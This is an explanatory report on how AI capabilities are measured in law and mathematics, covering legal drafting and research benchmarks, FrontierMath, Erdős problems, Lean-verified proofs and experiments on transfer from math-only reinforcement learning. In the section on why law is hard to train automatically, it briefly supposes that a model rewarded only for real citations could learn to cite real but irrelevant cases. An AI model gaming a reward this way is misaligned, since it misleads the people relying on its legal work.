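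Daniel Schwarcz, Sam Manning and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). They tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and Vincent AI, a legal product that bases its answers on legal sources it retrieves. The researchers gave 127 students from the universities of Michigan and Minnesota six tasks, such as writing an email to a client and drafting a contract or memo. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), Michigan's law school magazine, each student did two tasks with each tool and two with neither, and they made these assignments at random.

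This time quality improved as well as speed. Both tools raised it substantially on four of the six tasks, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Vincent AI's maker, vLex, says in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that its product hallucinated less than o1-preview and even less than the students, though vLex has an interest in that result.

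Together, the trials suggest that models' help with drafting lagged behind their exam scores and then began to catch up. The trials used different tasks and students, so they do not cleanly compare the models. They also measured uplift, the improvement in what a person can do with a model's help, rather than what a model can draft alone. Experienced lawyers might gain less than students did.

### Carrying a long matter through

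Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released the Legal Agent Benchmark in 2026 to test longer assignments. In one task, the agent receives a folder of contracts from a company that is up for sale. It must find the terms that restrict a change of ownership and write a full report for the team handling the deal. Harvey published more than 1,200 such tasks in 24 practice areas, with over 75,000 criteria in total, and keeps a separate set private for testing. A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion for that task.

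Early scores were very low. In Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, Claude Opus 4.7 came first, completing 7.1% of tasks, and GPT-5.5 completed 2.1%. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, then ran 120 private tasks with its own software. In *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (July 2026), Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2%, and 13 of the 28 models completed no tasks.

As of 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the best score, 27.1%, in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), another run of Harvey's private tasks. It met 96.3% of the individual criteria. These figures do not form a single trend, because the evaluators used different software, judges and versions of the tasks.

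The gap between 27% and 96% comes from the scoring rule. Harvey's public tasks have about 62 criteria each. If a model had an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet all 62 only about 10% of the time. The real figure is higher, probably because failures cluster in the harder tasks. Near the top, small gains in the share of criteria met also produce large gains in the share of tasks completed. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the criteria, 1.7 points below Gemini 4 Argon, but completed 16.3% of the tasks, almost 11 points below.

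Drozdov and colleagues defend this strictness for legal research by arguing that one missed exception or outdated rule can change the conclusion. That is a good reason to read a model's work before filing it. But a supervising lawyer can often add one missing point to a long report in a few minutes, so a low completion rate understates how useful the draft is. Neither Vals AI nor Artificial Analysis reports how often a lawyer's own work would meet every criterion, and that rate is unlikely to be 100%.

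Artificial Analysis later added a check for hallucinations. In its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a deliverable receives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The table shows some scores from early December 2026.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
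| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3, from Meta, met more of the criteria than any other model here but completed less than half as many tasks as the leader. The check probably also helps explain why Vals AI, which has no such check, ranks Muse Wonder Full above GPT-6.2 Astra, while Artificial Analysis ranks it below.

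Among legal tasks, models' performance on long assignments thus lagged furthest behind their exam results. Some other legal work has hardly been measured. Drozdov and colleagues left out strategy, client counselling, negotiation and drafting choices because these have no single correct answer.

### Why law is hard to train automatically

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a program that can check whether an answer is right. This is possible for some exam questions. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark made from 340 law exams, has 7,537 questions, of which 4,696 are multiple choice and don't need a human marker. The other 2,841 are open-ended, like most questions from clients.

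For those questions, a program can check that a cited case exists and that a quotation appears in it, but deciding whether the case supports the argument takes legal judgement. A model rewarded only for real citations could learn to cite real but irrelevant cases.

Lawyers also disagree about how to grade answers. When Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys mark the same 341 rubric items, any two of them agreed on about 83%, even though the questions had been reviewed to ensure that their answers were objective. Vals AI adds that some questions have an almost limitless number of suitable sources, and that correct answers change when legislatures or courts change the law. Mathematics problems with numerical answers don't have these difficulties.

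Expert time is expensive too. Each question in Legal Research Bench took about four hours of attorneys' time. At that rate, a modest training set of 10,000 questions would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one lawyer. Training questions need less care than test questions, so they would take less time, but still far more than arithmetic problems, which a program can generate and mark for almost nothing.

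### Rubrics and the gains of 2026

These obstacles may be shrinking. Once lawyers have written a rubric, a second language model can grade answers against it, and a developer could use the grades as a training reward. Drozdov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in this role and found that it agreed with the majority of the three attorneys on 87.4% of the items, which they point out is higher than the agreement between attorneys. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because a majority vote averages out individual mistakes and so is easier to agree with than one person. In judging whether a whole answer was fully correct, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority on 86.7% of answers, and the attorneys agreed with one another on 87.9%.

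Rubrics now cover more than research. *PLawBench* (2026) applies them to consulting with clients, analysing cases and drafting legal documents, and Harvey has made its 75,000 criteria public. Developers therefore have many legal tasks with detailed marking guides, although outsiders cannot tell which developers have trained on them.

Recent gains fit the idea that the lag is temporary. On the leaderboard for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, scored 20.7%, and by 5 November its Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 55.8%. The newer model scored at least 24 percentage points higher in each of the eight areas of law. In family law, the hardest area, the score rose from 5% to 45%.

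Scores on long tasks rose similarly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. From the first model to the second, the share of tasks completed rose from 7.1% to 16.3% in Vals AI's run and from 8.6% to 15.0% in Artificial Analysis's. Each evaluator tested both models under the same rules, so comparing the models within one evaluator's results is sounder than comparing results across evaluators. However, the private tasks resemble Harvey's public ones, so part of the gain could come from practice on that format.

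### The three explanations in law

The measurement explanation accounts for a good deal in law, because tools and scoring rules affect the results so much. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Astra for Law, which combines GPT-6 Astra with a search index of American law and instructions for legal work. OpenAI tested it on 200 questions from Legal Research Bench. Mint's *OpenAI launches Astra for Law in US* reports that Astra for Law scored 54%, while GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search scored 38.7%. The gain of about 15 points came from better sources and instructions, without a new general model. OpenAI ran this test itself, but Vals AI independently measured GPT-6 Astra at 39.4%, close to OpenAI's 38.7%.

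Either a single underlying ability or better research skills would explain why Google's newer model improved in every area of law at once, since research skills help with family law and health law alike. OpenAI's results fit the single-ability explanation less well. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.1% on legal research, and the later flagship GPT-6 Astra scored almost 9 points lower. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the drop could be due to chance, but the scores don't show the rise expected from a more capable general model.

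Results on legal research and long legal tasks give stronger evidence of separate abilities. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 50.5% on Legal Research Bench, while Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 38.5%. In Vals AI's run of Harvey's tasks, Muse Spark Open completed 30 of the 120 and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 11. Both gaps are larger than chance would usually produce, so the reversal counts against the strict view that a single ability determines performance on both. However, comparing dozens of models will turn up some reversals by luck, and the software that runs the agents may suit one model better than another.

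GPT-4's exam result was therefore good evidence that it had improved at recalling legal rules and applying them in short answers, but weak evidence about research, drafting and long assignments, which depend partly on other skills and on the tools used with the model. A law firm choosing a research tool by LegalBench score in early 2026 would have picked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which came tenth of 13 in Drozdov and colleagues' test.

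## Mathematics from school contests to research problems

Models' scores have risen further in mathematics than in law. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, AI systems still found high-school mathematics difficult in mid-2024. By the end of 2025 they were solving extremely hard problems written for top experts, and in 2026 they began to settle questions that had been open for decades. One likely reason is that mathematical answers can be checked automatically with little effort, which is not true of most legal work.

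### Why mathematics suits automatic rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes the reasoning in a model's successful attempts more likely, so the model has to succeed at least occasionally. Cheap marking therefore matters most for hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. A single attempt will almost certainly fail and earn no reward. With 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

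1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73,

so the model will usually have a success to learn from, and a program can mark all 64 attempts at almost no cost.

A program that checks only the final answer will accept a correct answer that the model reached by bad reasoning or a lucky guess. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, avoids this problem because its kernel, a small program, checks every step. A developer can therefore reward a model for a complete proof.

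Proofs in ordinary language are much harder to mark. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) makes this point about First Proof, a project that gives AI systems problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that the second round needed 30 expert referees for 39 submissions, with two or three reading each one. The AI systems earned at least one passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems.

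### From the first reasoning models to olympiad gold

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 that December. Both are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They raised OpenAI's best score on OTIS Mock AIME from almost nothing to 73%.

The next landmark was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. It has six problems, worth 7 points each, and contestants must write full proofs. In 2024, Google DeepMind entered two systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. People translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

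In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. This time the companies used language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the contest's time limit. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI recruited former medallists to grade its answers.

OpenAI described its olympiad entry as an experimental general-purpose reasoning model, not one built for the contest. Google DeepMind said it had given its model a curated collection of good solutions and some general hints on approaching olympiad problems. A general-purpose model can therefore have had a lot of training in mathematics. OpenAI has disclosed less about its recent models than about GPT-4, for which it named two sets of practice problems.

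### FrontierMath Tier 4 and its correction

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of unpublished problems written by expert mathematicians. The hardest group, Tier 4, includes problems that would take a specialist several days. The model can reason at length and run Python code. It submits a short program that returns the answer and does not have to prove anything.

| Model | Time of test | Tier 4 score | Problems scored |
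|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 2% | 48 |
| Best model at launch | July 2025 | about 5% | original set |
| GPT-5 Pro | late 2025 | 13% | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | 19% | 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | 41, corrected |

Epoch AI changed the test several times. In November 2025 it raised the token limit per problem tenfold because more models were reaching it, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Two months later it found that its grader had marked correct answers to one problem as wrong. Technical faults also lowered some early scores. Grok 4 had connection errors on 8 of 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally had to count those as failures.

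The largest change came in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records corrections to 12 problems and the removal of 7 more, so 19 of the original 50 had faults. Two of the remaining 43 are public and do not count towards the score, so a score of 97.6% means 40 problems out of 41.

The correction explains little of the rise. Even if no model could have earned credit on any of the 19 faulty problems, a model that scored 5% on the original 50 would have scored about 8% on the 31 sound ones, still far below 97.6%.

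OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it, which raises the question of contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, five of them from the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. It therefore did better on the unseen problems, the opposite of what contamination would produce. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in the corrected set, so it missed at most one of those that OpenAI had not seen.

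### Open problems on a fixed budget

Unsolved problems are a stronger test because the model cannot have memorised the solutions. But announcements that a model has solved one are hard to interpret. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed in 2026 that developers announce their successes but not their failures. Outsiders often do not know how much the attempts cost, how much people helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

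According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved 10 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In fact, the model had found solutions that other people had already published.

By 2026 models were producing real solutions. In May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that an OpenAI researcher acknowledged the company had also tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI did not say how many.

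FrontierMath Erdős supplies that missing number for a fixed set of problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, without internet access or human help.

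Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five general-purpose models. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture with a counterexample, at a cost of $218, and proved another at a cost of $247.

A difference of two problems in one run could easily be luck. Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. Astra solved the same two conjectures every time, in six attempts out of six and four out of four, so those successes were not luck. It also solved three others at least once, but none of the remaining 63 in a total of 172 attempts. The further attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Epoch AI did not report similar repeats for the other models, so the comparison between models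 is weaker than the evidence about Astra itself.

The 3% probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can itself be a large project. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked a deep result that the argument used. A model that found a correct argument but ran out of money while formalising it would score zero.

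Systems built for proofs have also solved Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an agent that searches for formal proofs and resolved 9 of 353 statements earlier in 2026. Its success rate was also about 3%, but nobody had selected those statements for difficulty, so the similar rates do not show that the general-purpose model and the specialised agent are equally good.

By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

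### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an "internal frontier model", which the company had not released.

In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) calculated that the release claimed some result on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model, or about 9%. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems tried, and solutions to special cases of a further 27% of the 372. The average result used roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time.

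These rates cannot be compared with Astra's 3%, because OpenAI chose its own problems and budget. Leech and colleagues also note that an earlier OpenAI announcement implied a success rate of 45%. The rate evidently depends heavily on which problems a developer counts.

About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. The others rest on arguments in ordinary language, and reviewers soon found mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. OpenAI revised 14 others.

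The share with Lean proofs was still about 42% in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some of the unformalised proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model had failed to solve.

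It is also uncertain how much the model did alone. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can run the model. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. The manuscripts are good evidence of a large advance in research mathematics, even if many need correction, but they contain almost no information about the training behind it.

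### What a Lean proof settles

A Lean proof shows that a formal statement is true. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, and somebody has to understand the argument before others can build on it.

The Navier–Stokes problem concerns equations for the motion of fluids and is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a reward of $1 million. OpenAI published a claimed solution in September 2026, with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

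OpenAI next claimed to have solved the first half of another Millennium problem, on the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and accepted the result on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. The second half of the problem remains open.

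On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof, which was about 17 million lines long, with an internal version of Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the Lean statement correctly expressed the hypothesis and that several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

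Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. People at Anthropic, working with Claude, then cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and that version also passed the checks. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers is less complete because it relies on 13 unproved assumptions.

The proof is almost certainly correct, but it doesn't clearly show what Claude can do alone. Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his own knowledge of parts of the subject. In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, had not decided whether to pay him, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

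### What else moved

If training in mathematics alone had caused the jump, scores in other fields should have risen much less. Two other tests allow a rough comparison. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver works out the rule behind a puzzle from a few coloured grids. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-written questions in many academic subjects, with a large share in mathematics. The figures below cover only its text questions.

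On FrontierMath Tier 4, the gain in log-odds is ln(0.976 / 0.024) − ln(0.05 / 0.95) = 3.7 + 2.9, or about 6.6. The table also lists the gains on the other two tests.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% | 97.6% | 93 | 6.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% | 95.0% | 92 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 13.4% | 61.4% | 48 | 2.3 |

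Scores on the puzzles rose about as much as scores in mathematics, so the jump was not confined to mathematics. This could reflect a broad improvement in reasoning or separate training for each test, since a program can check a completed puzzle grid as easily as a numerical answer. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose much less, even though most of its answers are also easy to check, so ease of checking cannot be the whole explanation. Many of its questions require specialised knowledge, which practice at reasoning may not supply.

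Several things limit the comparison:

- **Dates and models.** The FrontierMath scores run from July 2025 to September 2026. Humanity's Last Exam appeared in January 2025 and ARC-AGI-2 that March, and their earlier scores come from other models. No single pair of models made all three gains.
- **Problem sets.** Only the later FrontierMath score uses the corrected problems. On the assumption above, that none of the 19 faulty problems could earn credit, the gain falls from 6.6 to about 6.1.
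- **Small numbers.** Near 100%, one problem matters a great deal. If GPT-6 Astra had solved 39 of the 41 problems instead of 40, the gain would have been about 5.9.
- **Slopes.** The three tests may have different slopes. With a slope of 0.2 for FrontierMath and 0.07 for Humanity's Last Exam, a rise of 33 points in ability would produce both gains in the table.

The last limit is the most serious. The slopes cannot be determined from the table, and a test that mixes many subjects and levels of difficulty would tend to have a flatter slope. The gap between 6.6 and 2.3 is therefore suggestive, but it does not prove that mathematical ability grew almost three times as much as general academic ability.

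Comparing two models on the same test avoids the problem of slopes, because their scores can be ranked whatever the shape of the curve. In OpenAI's own table for the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, a result OpenAI had no reason to overstate. Of the two, only Astra solved any problems on FrontierMath Erdős. Astra also did no better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on legal research. The strongest model in mathematics was thus not the strongest everywhere, which is easier to explain if models have some separate abilities. Claude models have tended to be weaker in mathematics than their general level would suggest.

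### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A jump in one score may be part of steady progress, so it helps to ask whether progress itself became faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the time horizon estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, meaning the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time;
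- an index of mathematical ability that Epoch AI calculated from several tests, including FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME;
- a similar index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning tasks.

Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so that a constant doubling time would appear as a straight line. It fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, meaning constant progress, and the most extreme rose towards infinity at a fixed date.

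A flexible curve can always follow past data closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results not used to fit them. For example, it fitted each curve to Capabilities Index data up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again after each. It mainly compared the curves by their average error over the following six months, giving large errors more weight. Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with different ways of selecting models, and its main conclusions held.

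Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Capabilities Index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures about as well, so the study gives no precise rate.

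Within the few months when reasoning models appeared, developers also began doing more reinforcement learning, using more computing power for each answer and having models write out their reasoning. Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of these changes. The three measures also overlap, because mathematics tests contribute to both the Capabilities Index and the mathematics index, and all three lean towards mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in fields where answers are harder to check.

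Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Its tasks are also scored automatically, but a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on this kind of setting. If so, the faster progress elsewhere depended partly on what developers trained models to do, as the separate-abilities explanation predicts. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

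## Experiments that train a model on mathematics alone

Researchers train smaller, open models only on mathematics problems to test whether this improves performance in other fields, comparing the models' scores in those fields before and after training. Any change outside mathematics is called transfer, and it can be a gain or a loss.

The single-ability explanation predicts that successful training in mathematics will also raise scores in science and programming, while the separate-abilities explanation predicts that those scores will stay level, or fall if the model loses old skills as it learns new ones. The experiments found gains outside mathematics, but they were smaller and less consistent than the headline figures suggest.

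### An audit of open models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open reasoning models with the models their developers had started from. They used 12 tests in three groups:

- mathematics: AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 (American school contests), MATH500 and OlympiadBench;
- other reasoning: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming), ACPBench (planning) and HeadQA (exams for healthcare specialists);
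- tasks that need little reasoning: CoQA (questions about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time), IFEval (following exact instructions) and HaluEval (spotting false statements).

Each model's Transferability Index is its average gain outside mathematics divided by its average gain in mathematics. An index of zero means no transfer, and a negative index means the model improved in mathematics but got worse outside it.

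The published comparison by Huan and colleagues covers nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers, and six trained by reinforcement learning. On the non-reasoning tasks, all nine fine-tuned models had a negative index, while five of the six reinforcement learning models had a positive one. Huan and colleagues concluded that the training method mattered more than the model's size or family.

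The audit cannot establish this by itself, because the two groups had different starting points. Seven of the nine fine-tuned models began as models that already followed instructions well. All six reinforcement learning models began as base models, five of which followed instructions less well. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 80.0% on IFEval in its instruction-trained version and 47.4% in its base version. Most of the fine-tuned models therefore had more instruction-following ability to lose.

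DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, rose from 10.7% to 57.0% on AIME 2024 but fell from 83.8% to 59.8% on IFEval and from 52.1% to 25.5% on HaluEval. Its index for non-reasoning tasks was only −6.8%, which understates these losses because the formula divides them by a very large gain in mathematics.

### The same problems taught in two ways

To remove the difference in starting points, Huan and colleagues trained one model themselves, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, which has about 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They collected about 47,000 mathematics problems and used them in two ways.

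For supervised fine-tuning, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions, and the researchers kept those with correct final answers. They made one version from solutions with long reasoning and another from solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its reasoning mode off. For reinforcement learning, the model being trained made 16 attempts at each problem, without being shown a worked solution, and earned a reward for each correct final answer.

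The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned, long reasoning | Fine-tuned, reasoning mode off | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
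| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

After reinforcement learning, the model scored higher on all 12 tests. Imitating long solutions raised AIME scores almost as much, but the model got worse at programming and at all four non-reasoning tasks.

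### Working out the Transferability Index

The index starts from relative gains. For each test, Huan and colleagues divide the rise in the score by the base model's score, and then average these gains within each group of tests:

gain = (new score − base score) / base score

index = 100% × (average gain in the other group) / (average gain in mathematics).

For the reinforcement learning model, the average gain in mathematics is

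(3.28 + 3.09 + 0.45 + 0.21) / 4 = 1.76.

The four gains in other reasoning, in the order of the table, average

(0.35 + 0.37 + 5.11 + 0.07) / 4 = 1.48,

so the index is 1.48 / 1.76, or about 84%. It seems to show that the model gained almost as much in other reasoning as in mathematics.

Most of that comes from ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%. Without this test, the average gain is 0.26 and the index falls to about 15%. CoQA has the same effect on the non-reasoning tasks, where the index is about 29% with CoQA and about 5% without it.

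The published table also contains errors. It lists the index as 79.6% when the correct value is 84%, and the average "other reasoning" score as 60.0 when the four scores average 51.0. For the model fine-tuned on long reasoning, it lists an index of 68.6%, but the formula gives about 86%. This may be a copying mistake, since 68.6 is also that model's ACPBench score. With the correct figures, fine-tuning on long reasoning scores slightly higher than reinforcement learning in this group, although it made the model worse at programming and healthcare questions. Without ACPBench, the fine-tuned model's index is about zero.

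A small gain in mathematics can also inflate the index. The model fine-tuned with reasoning mode off improved least in mathematics and had an index of 741.5%.

Relative gains exaggerate progress from a low starting score, including in mathematics, where the base model scored about 10% on AIME. Log-odds reduce this distortion. On that scale, the reinforcement learning model also improved outside mathematics, but much less. It gained an average of 1.44 in mathematics and 0.40 on the three other reasoning tests besides ACPBench, or about 28% as much. On the non-reasoning tasks besides CoQA, it gained about 13% as much as in mathematics.

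### Missing ability or missing answer format

A base model may fail a test because it cannot solve the problems, or because it does not give its answers in the form the marking program requires. Base models learn to continue text, so they may keep writing after they answer or never choose an option. Further training on questions and answers in almost any subject can correct this behavior.

The model's low ACPBench score before training seems to be largely due to answers in the wrong format. Huan and colleagues used only the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, and 10.7% is worse than random guessing would score on questions with fewer than ten options. After training, all three versions scored between 65% and 70%, including the one that had hardly improved on AIME. If better reasoning had caused the rise, the versions that improved most in mathematics should have gained most on ACPBench.

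A second team's results support the same conclusion. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same base model on ACPBench with different settings, and it scored 54.3%. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, their version scored 66.1%, almost the same as the 65.4% that Huan and colleagues found, so the two teams' scores differ mainly for the base model. With 54.3% as the starting score, Huan and colleagues' index for other reasoning would be about 14%, though this mixes results from two test set-ups.

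Answer format also explains part of the damage from fine-tuning. HaluEval asks for a yes or no, so guessing at random would score about 50%. The fine-tuned models scored 2% to 3%, which poor judgement alone cannot explain. Alibaba's own finished version of Qwen3-14B, which can switch its reasoning mode on and off, shows a similar drop. Turning reasoning on lowered its score from 70.7% to 5.5% on HaluEval and from 44.1% to 2.6% on CoQA, although its knowledge was the same in both modes.

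In one example from Huan and colleagues, the task was to write a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. The reinforcement learning model wrote an email but left out the brackets. The fine-tuned model repeatedly reasoned about the instructions, at one point producing more than 3,000 repetitive tokens, and never wrote the email.

A format failure still leaves someone without the email they need. However, a developer can usually fix the format with a little extra training, and a change in format is weak evidence of whether reasoning ability has transferred. GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench are better evidence because the base model already scored 43% and 30% on them. The reinforcement learning model scored 15 and 11 points higher.

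### Why imitation changes more of the model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning makes answers that the model already produces more likely, whereas fine-tuning pushes it towards text that another model wrote, including habits of style unrelated to correctness.

Huan and colleagues compared the probabilities that the base and trained models gave to each next token. They used KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another and is zero when the two are identical. On IFEval, which is unrelated to mathematics, the divergence was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after fine-tuning with reasoning mode off. On MATH500, the figures were 0.084 and 0.372.

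Some tokens in the trained models' answers would not have been the base model's first choice. On a short algebra puzzle, the reinforcement learning model's answer had 15 such tokens, such as "define" and "add". The fine-tuned model's answer had 390, many of them words like "wait" and "alternatively", but it was also much longer, so the raw counts overstate the difference. On the email request, the fine-tuned model again often used "wait" and "maybe", a habit from its training on mathematics.

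### The same training on a second model family

Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on about 48,000 problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. Gemma-3-12B-IT is a Google model that already follows instructions. They tested both on four mathematics benchmarks and 14 others. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, before and after reinforcement learning.

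| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
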